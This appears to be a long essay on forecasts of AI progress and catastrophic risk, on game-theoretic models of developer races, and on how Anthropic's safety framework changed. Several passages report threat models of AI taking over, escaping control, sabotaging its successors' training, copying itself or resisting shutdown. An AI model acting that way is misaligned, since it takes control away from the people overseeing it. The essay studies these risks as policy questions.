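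Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. Revenue is harder to explain away than test scores because customers presumably pay for usefulness, although some may be paying in the hope of future benefits.

Some of the dates for AGI on Metaculus moved later between 2025 and 2026, even as benchmark scores rose faster than expected. Progress has also been a little slower than in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

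In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected the agreement to come in 2050. A quarter of the probability fell before 2039. Under the survey's demanding definition, a commercially available system would have to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

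A panel can badly underestimate test scores and still be right about 2050 if the tests don't measure the remaining obstacles. The question is also about what panelists will come to believe, which isn't quite the same as what will be true. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a similar question caused confusion in LEAP's first report, and the institute revised it after readers objected.

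### What AI researchers expect

LEAP panelists are a small, carefully chosen group. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed a much wider group four times since 2016. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

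People who use evidence well shouldn't be able to guess which way they will next change their minds. If they expect to be more convinced next year, they should be more convinced already. In these surveys, the predicted date moved earlier every time, most sharply between 2022 and 2023. Each survey reached different people, so the shift doesn't prove that individuals were slow to learn, but it fits the other evidence that experts have been updating their views after events instead of anticipating them.

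The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2024, AI Impacts asked experts when every occupation could be automated. The median answer was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. An occupation is mostly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. A minister who wants one expert date could get either, depending on how the adviser phrased the question.

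The largest surprise has come in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though Todd cautions that full validation could take several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

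### Being wrong about speed and being wrong about danger

Most researchers in these surveys see a danger. AI Impacts asked them for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) records a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. In 2024 the mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, rose only to 18.3%, but the median doubled to 10%, so the typical researcher had become more worried.

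The question covers more than extinction, and only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. The results depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the question, but most of them had presumably come because the subject already worried them. AI Impacts used a better method, inviting researchers based on their publications, but worried researchers may still be more likely to reply.

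In its 2022 tournament, FRI found no agreement about the danger among the people who predicted AI progress well, so we can't simply defer to them. The correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. This makes some sense, since knowing how soon a system will win a mathematics medal is little help in judging whether anybody can control its successors.

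Speed affects the danger all the same, because it determines how long people have to prepare. In May and June 2026 LEAP asked for the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended strongly on how fast AI advances before 2030:

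| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| **Rapid progress** (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose an expert accepts these figures, a 10% risk by 2100 if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the expert later raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the risk rises to 6.8%. By underestimating the chance of rapid progress, the expert had missed nearly half of the risk, even though the estimates of the danger at each speed stayed the same.

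The low estimates have another weakness. Some LEAP panelists doubted that a catastrophe would get so large, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That assumes the second step of the argument for hope, that decision-makers who see signals will act on them. A government therefore can't use these low estimates to justify inaction.

The panel does expect warnings of that kind. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave only 35%.

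### The Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which dangers need attention first and who should deal with them. Estimates of extinction risk don't cover either question. The study used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

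The panel considered 24 risks, and for most questions each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm by how likely they thought each was over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

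Assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| **Centralization of power** | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% |

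The severity scores are almost identical, so the order means little. The inclusion of competition is more notable. The study uses "competitive dynamics" to mean that developers or states, racing for commercial or strategic advantage, become more likely to release unsafe systems. Competition is therefore mostly a cause of the other harms rather than a separate harm, and these experts rated it about as severe as AI-enabled weapons.

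The experts also thought competition was one of the easier risks to reduce. They estimated that if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts, the chance of catastrophic harm from competition would fall from 16.6% to about 7%, while the chance from dangerous capabilities would still be 12%. Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher starting estimates had more room to fall, so the drop may not mean that competition is easy to control.

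The panel held governance bodies and companies that develop general-purpose AI mainly responsible for AI risks, but judged users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable. It rated developers as only moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly through lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. This weakens the argument that self-interest will make leaders careful. The argument may hold for extinction, but leaders would suffer much less than everybody else from most of the harms on this list.

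Saeri and colleagues conclude that a developer who slows down bears the losses alone while society gets most of the benefit, which makes this a collective action problem. They also fear that companies under competitive pressure will press governments for weaker rules, which would weaken both of the groups with the most responsibility. The ratings are consistent with this explanation, but they record only what experts believe about competition, so they can't show that companies behave this way or how competition affects safety testing.

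The Delphi panel's probabilities are probably too high. Some panelists nominated themselves, and the panel is made up of specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. In a roughly comparable forecast, LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave almost the same chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, before counting the 23 other risks. Its definition includes political harms that LEAP left out, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

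### Do the experts overstate the catastrophic risk?

Many informed people think the evidence does not yet support talk of catastrophe. Their best argument concerns recursive self-improvement, because the most alarming forecasts rely on AI speeding up its own development until nobody can keep up. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) accepts that some systems can already propose and test changes to themselves, but says this doesn't by itself show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Recent gains have also depended on huge increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. In a small online survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

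Sceptics can also point out that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. People who believe that AI might kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying the question, so a specialist's high estimate of the risk may partly explain why they chose the job.

Two studies in November 2026 tested the argument about acceleration, with conflicting results. METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. A few days later, OpenAI published richer data on its own work and found only a small increase on a similar measure, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The difference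 between the companies may be real. Either way, outsiders can't yet say with confidence that AI progress has become self-reinforcing.

People who take the risk seriously can reply that it is unwise to rely on slow progress, because forecasters have often expected it and been wrong. Superforecasters, whose caution the sceptics cite, gave the Mathematical Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. Even a small risk can also be far too large. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, and few people would board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing.

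The reply is convincing about speed, but it doesn't show that advanced AI would escape control. Paul Christiano has become more worried that it might. In 2013 he expected control to keep roughly in step with capabilities. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November he said that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security had improved.

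Alarm from someone who once gave good reasons for optimism is stronger evidence than another warning from someone who was always alarmed. But Christiano is one person, and forecasts of disaster within months are rare even among people who work on AI risk. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that people should expect faster progress but worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

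Other insiders' estimates are hard to combine. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. They disagree deeply, but part of the spread comes from their answering different questions.

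### How independent are the outside experts?

Governments that distrust AI companies will turn to outside experts, but industry dominates the field those experts come from. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that nearly 70% of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004, and that companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. An academic who wants to study the most capable systems therefore usually needs a company's cooperation.

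Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence in their report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. METR takes no money from AI companies, but its access depends on their policies, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees. Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw.

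None of this shows that METR softened its findings. It reported a larger acceleration at Anthropic than OpenAI's staff found at their own company. The more serious problem is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the result. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

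Alarmed experts aren't fully independent of each other either. Cotra and Christiano, two of the most prominent voices in November, are married, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. Agreement among ten people in a small circle who have talked to each other is weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

It is much harder to show that industry ties change what experts conclude. If these ties made experts complacent, we might expect people chosen without regard to AI careers to be more worried. LEAP's superforecasters, who were chosen mainly for their success at predicting geopolitical events, are only slightly more likely than its experts to expect a major AI-driven harm by 2050 (70% against 62%). In other LEAP surveys, the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts of AI's impact. Several AI company employees also give higher estimates of extinction risk than the typical researcher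 in the AI Impacts surveys.

This is weak evidence against the simple story that industry funding makes experts more reassuring. All these groups rely on information that companies choose to release, and industry could influence which questions researchers study without changing their answers. Employees also have their own incentives, both to stay quiet and to make their work sound momentous.

A proper test would compare similar researchers with and without company funding. The existing surveys are poorly suited to this. Saeri and colleagues reported their panel's answers only in aggregate, which protects the panelists but hides any difference between employers. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and frontier developers publish fewer than they used to, so its surveys probably underrepresent the people who know most about the newest systems.

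## Does competition make developers cut safety, in theory and in experiments?

The Delphi panel's experts considered competition a serious risk. Game theory can show when a race gives a developer a reason to be less careful, and a recent experiment studied how people behave in one. Whether competition makes developers cut safety depends mostly on who suffers from an accident, what customers can see, and how much the loser of the race still gets.

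### A model of the race

Several later models build on one from 2013, the year of Muehlhauser's question. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
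3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0.

The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. In a commercial race we can also read *e* as the share of the prize a company loses by coming second.

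Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by skimping. If it goes just below that, its AI works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). So it pays the follower to undercut when

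*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore be no safer than Δ/*e*. It has no reason to be less safe, since it is already winning and further cuts would only make a disaster more likely. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

Here is how it works out for a lead of 0.2:

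| | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader's safety** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Chance of disaster** | 80% | 60% |
| **Expected payoffs (leader, follower)** | 0.2 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| **Payoffs if both chose complete safety** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.5 |

To check the case of *e* = 0.5, suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.5. The follower could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by losing, so it would undercut the leader. If the leader drops to 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to win. It can get 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it stops undercutting.

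Both teams would be better off with complete safety when *e* = 0.5, which makes the race a collective action problem. When *e* = 1, the follower gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to agree to a truce unless someone offers it a share.

The formula can slightly overstate safety when *e* is below 1. A follower that expects to lose can set its safety as low as it likes without being worse off, and the leader then has to cut safety further to stay in front. With *e* = 0.5, any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4 is stable. The teams reach 0.4 if they start safe and undercut each other a little at a time, which is how Armstrong and colleagues picture the race.

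### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters much more than skimping on safety. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. With μ = 1, the gap is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The leader takes fewer safety precautions when the gap is smaller, so adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely.

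They also compare three situations that differ in what the teams know. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1. The percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows what values of μ and *e* would describe the real race.

| Chance of disaster if teams know... | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **nobody's capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
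| **only their own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| **everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A race is safest when the teams don't know where they stand, because a small cut in safety then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. Once the teams know the gap between them, the follower can see exactly how much safety it must cut to win, and the leader has to respond.

The other two situations are harder to rank. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, and with *e* = 0.5 the risk in the table is higher than when every team knows everything. But if skill matters a great deal, a weak team is unlikely to win, and even less likely with more competitors. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability.

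The model assumes that all of the danger comes from competition, so it can't be used to estimate how much actually does. Its only disadvantage to safety is that a team may fall behind its rivals, so a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety. A real monopolist would still save money and time by skimping. Each team in the model also chooses only once and can't reconsider after seeing what the others do.

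### Can rivals stop together?

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that last assumption. They study two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. A disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk of one at each moment rises as the more advanced firm pushes its technology further. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep earning money from what they have built.

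A firm that goes a little further raises its profits by some percentage but takes some risk of losing all its future profits. As long as the gain is larger than the risk, the firm continues whatever its rival does, like the hockey teams that play without helmets. Once the risk exceeds the gain, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

If each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to race against, will want to stop too.

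Competition still makes the outcome more dangerous. In one example, a firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is. With the values used to chart this example, a firm whose rival never started would stop when the disaster rate reached about 0.43 per unit of time, while two evenly matched firms can continue until it reaches 0.8. Even the firm without an active rival accepts some risk, because it wants the profits.

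Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms are slow enough to detect that a rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to race until disaster strikes. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival carries on, and the risk of disaster keeps growing until the rival finds out. Both firms also race on if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the type that never stops, because stopping first then looks pointless. Faster detection doesn't always help, since it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

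This doesn't contradict the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because the two papers are about different information. Armstrong and colleagues consider whether developers know how capable a rival is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh consider whether they know that a rival has stopped. A developer can learn from benchmark scores how close its rivals are, which may encourage it to cut corners. If an inspector confirms that a rival has halted a training run, the developer can more easily halt its own.

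Some company leaders say they would favor a pause in AI development if their competitors paused too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These statements don't commit the companies to anything, but if they are sincere, the obstacle is verification and trust, and a treaty or a regulator would not have to force companies into something they oppose.

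Firms may also race when they expect the outcome to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, these firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed.

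*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about races in which the winner takes nearly everything, and calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region". Within it, the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect whether a firm delays, because everyone shares the risk. A firm that stays out of the race gives up the prize and still suffers any disaster its rival causes.

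This weakens the part of the argument for hope that relies on self-interest. Fear of dying gives a company a reason to want all developers to slow down, but much less reason to slow down alone.

### What people did in an experiment

Modelers assume that people work out the best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and had them race in pairs for real money, each playing a company developing a technology.

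In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. For example, a player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

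Players who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. So if both players were reckless, they would lose nothing on average when the risk was low, but would lose most of their potential earnings when it was high.

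Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90% to be more careful than those facing 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. But the average player chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and the choice of gamble did not predict how often a player did so.

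The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing the results from the other two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which suggests that risk matters somewhat. But about 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. When the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

In analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after a rival's Unsafe move, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 65%. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, and fell just short of statistical significance (p =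 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers ran two full versions of the main analysis. Being ahead was associated with fewer Unsafe choices in the version that included each player's opening move (p = 0.048), but the association was not significant in the version without it (p = 0.113). Both estimates apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

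The design also gave players who were behind an unusual reason to be reckless. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could take the higher payments for Unsafe at no risk. A company that is behind in AI lacks this protection, because its systems can cause an accident even if they aren't the best on the market.

The results fit the idea of a race to the bottom, but the experiment can't show whether competition causes people to take more risks, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group who developed the technology alone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the analysis also doesn't isolate the effect of one player's move on the next player's choice.

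Players also couldn't hurt anyone outside the race. An Unsafe player could ruin only himself and could take a prize from one rival. AI companies impose some of their risk on strangers, which gives them less reason to be careful than these players had. But companies also have lawyers, regulators and far more than £2 at stake, so it is hard to say whether they would behave better or worse.

### When competition rewards safety

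Companies in other industries often compete on safety. Customers pay extra, for example, for a car that protects them in a crash. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this could happen with AI. One provider sells access to a language model to several rival firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. The provider and the agencies can both pay for extra training to make this less likely.

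An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Each agency ignores what its rivals lose, and as a result the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. How much more depends on the number of firms, *m*, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with a number γ between 0 and 1. The benefit that one firm sees in an extra unit of safety exceeds the benefit to the whole industry by a factor of

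(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ).

For five firms with γ = 0.5, this is about 2.3. Extra training brings diminishing returns, so spending rises by less than that. If each doubling of safety training halves the chance of an accident, the firms aim for about 53% more training than would maximize their combined profits.

Adding competitors doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The comparison is between competing firms and firms that coordinate their spending to maximize their joint profit, and the coordinating firms may choose very little safety. Tsoy finds that stronger competition can reduce total investment in safety, because it lowers each firm's profits and so leaves each with less to gain from avoiding accidents.

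The provider may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it gets back only part of that value through the fees it negotiates with each one. Together the agencies would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately. The provider corresponds to a frontier developer, so even in this model the company that builds the AI may have too weak an incentive to make it safe. Tsoy also assumes that accidents are fairly minor and leaves out catastrophic risks.

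The papers reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions:

| | Who bears the cost of an accident | Can buyers reward safety? | What the loser of the race gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Armstrong and colleagues** | All teams equally | There are no buyers | 1 − *e* |
| **Fudenberg and Koh** | Both firms | No | A smaller profit |
| **Fernández Domingos and Han** | The winner, or both players after a tie | There are no buyers | Payments for each round, but no prize |
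| **Tsoy** | The firms that use the AI | Indirectly, by punishing accidents | A smaller market share |

### Who bears the harm?

None of these models includes bystanders, who would bear much of the harm from a real accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such externalities as a market failure and gives the example of AI that makes fake intimate images of real people. The victims aren't the company's customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Companies also have less reason to prevent a harm that is spread thinly over many people, comes late, or is hard to trace to its source.

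A monopolist would have this problem too, but competition makes it worse. Suppose another month of testing would lower the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. That month is worth $1 billion to society, but only $100 million to a developer that expects to pay for a tenth of any damage. A monopolist's customers would mostly wait for the product, so the delay might cost it $50 million, and it would run the tests. With a rival ready to take those customers, the delay might cost $300 million, and the developer would skip the tests.

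The law could close this gap by making developers pay for more of the damage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is unclear whether existing liability rules can do this. A court may struggle to trace an accident to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the company that built the application and the person who used it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition among frontier developers is producing a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk. It proposes that governments require these developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then insist on minimum precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed liability could deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. But nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so such a scheme would have to make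 developers pay in advance.

So the right model depends on the kind of accident. Tsoy's model fits everyday errors, because the businesses that use an AI system suffer from its errors and can complain or leave. The ordinary externality better describes harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack or a fake image. The 2013 assumption that a disaster is equally bad for every team fits only the most extreme cases, such as extinction.

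### Can buyers see how safe a system is?

Customers can reward only the safety they can observe. A business that uses a chatbot will notice if the chatbot invents refund policies or leaks private data. The business can't easily tell whether the developer tested the model properly for dangerous abilities or whether the model would resist being shut down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there is little public information about whether developers comply with their safety frameworks (their published policies on which capabilities require which safeguards) and that there are no standardised external audits. Even policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for new risks.

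Audits would help, but only up to a point. If an auditor could prove that one model was half as likely as another to help a terrorist build a weapon, most customers would still gain almost nothing personally from buying the safer model, because their choice would barely change their own chance of being attacked. They might pay a little more out of conscience or to protect their reputation. But a company in a hurry would probably choose the more capable model, especially if its competitors did the same.

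Christiano's argument that business incentives would keep AI under control is probably right about failures that show up in ordinary use. An AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes files will lose customers quickly, so competition should push developers to fix such problems. But competition gives them little reason to fix a system that behaves well for every customer and would fail only in a rare situation or once it became much more powerful. Developers could therefore get better at the control customers pay for while neglecting the control needed to prevent a catastrophe.

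### How much does the winner take?

In the 2013 model, the leader's level of safety depends heavily on *e*. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety if *e* is 0.2, meaning second place is worth 80% as much as first. If *e* is 0.9, the leader's safety falls to about 22%.

Today's AI market supports more than one company. OpenAI and Anthropic both have large revenues, and customers can switch between them. So the current commercial race looks more like one with a low *e*, in which coming second is disappointing but profitable.

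A race to AGI could be different because, if AI takes over the work of improving itself, a small lead might grow until nobody can catch up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about races between states, argues that it isn't obvious the winner would gain a decisive advantage, since rivals might copy the breakthrough or make it themselves soon afterwards.

A company that is convinced the winner will take everything has a reason to cut its precautions now, even if it is wrong, and its rivals then have to decide whether to follow. People who tell companies and governments that everything depends on being first may therefore be making the race more dangerous, whatever their intentions.

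Companies could make second place more attractive by promising in advance to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 model, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates that sharing the right percentage would remove the incentive to race regardless of the consequences. For the promise to be credible, rivals would have to believe beforehand that a court could still make the winner pay, even though a company that had just built AGI could be the richest and most powerful in the world.

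## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments under competition?

Frontier developers also make promises about how careful they will be, mostly in their safety frameworks. Publishing a framework costs a developer very little, but holding back a finished model can cost it months of sales. The best evidence of how competition affects these promises is therefore whether developers keep the expensive ones.

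### How a safety framework works

The developer picks a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that capability, tests new models against it, and adds safeguards when a model reaches it, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer should pause until they are.

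Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, governments got other big developers to promise frameworks modelled on these three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. Twenty companies signed the pledge. They agreed to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The pledge made no exception for what rivals might do.

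### Anthropic's promise to pause

The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures can't keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). This went further than a promise to delay a release, because a company that stops training also falls behind on its next model.

The first big revision, in October 2024, kept the promise but changed much of the rest of the policy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped relying on tests it had specified in advance because they might miss new risks or be too strict. It allowed up to six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter cycle had made teams put frequent testing ahead of other work. It also decided that an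 early ability of AI to copy itself and operate alone required more testing but did not by itself require stronger safeguards. None of these reasons involves competitors. Two of the changes made the policy easier to comply with, but Anthropic also added a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it will do alone:

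| What the AI can do | What every developer should be able to show | What Anthropic says about itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons** | Individuals and small teams don't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Expects to meet the standard |
| **Help expert-backed teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19** | The same, even for well-resourced attackers | Will extend its existing protections, with no forecast of meeting the standard |
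| **Sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors** | The AI won't make a later catastrophe much more likely | Expects to meet the standard |
| **Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams** | Neither users, states, employees nor the AI itself are likely to cause a catastrophe | Broadly expects to lead the industry, but can't guarantee safety |

Anthropic forecasts success for two of the four rows. It is less willing to commit itself on the other two, which would probably require security good enough to stop very well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

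Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could backfire. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Firstpost reported that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

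Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could already make that argument, it would wait until its own safeguards were as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless.

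That omission fits the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. Verification also matters, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The definition of "highly capable" may soon matter. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy defined it as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace had very roughly doubled is close to that. However, METR was measuring the company's overall pace, not judging a model, and Anthropic had revised the policy at least four times by July.

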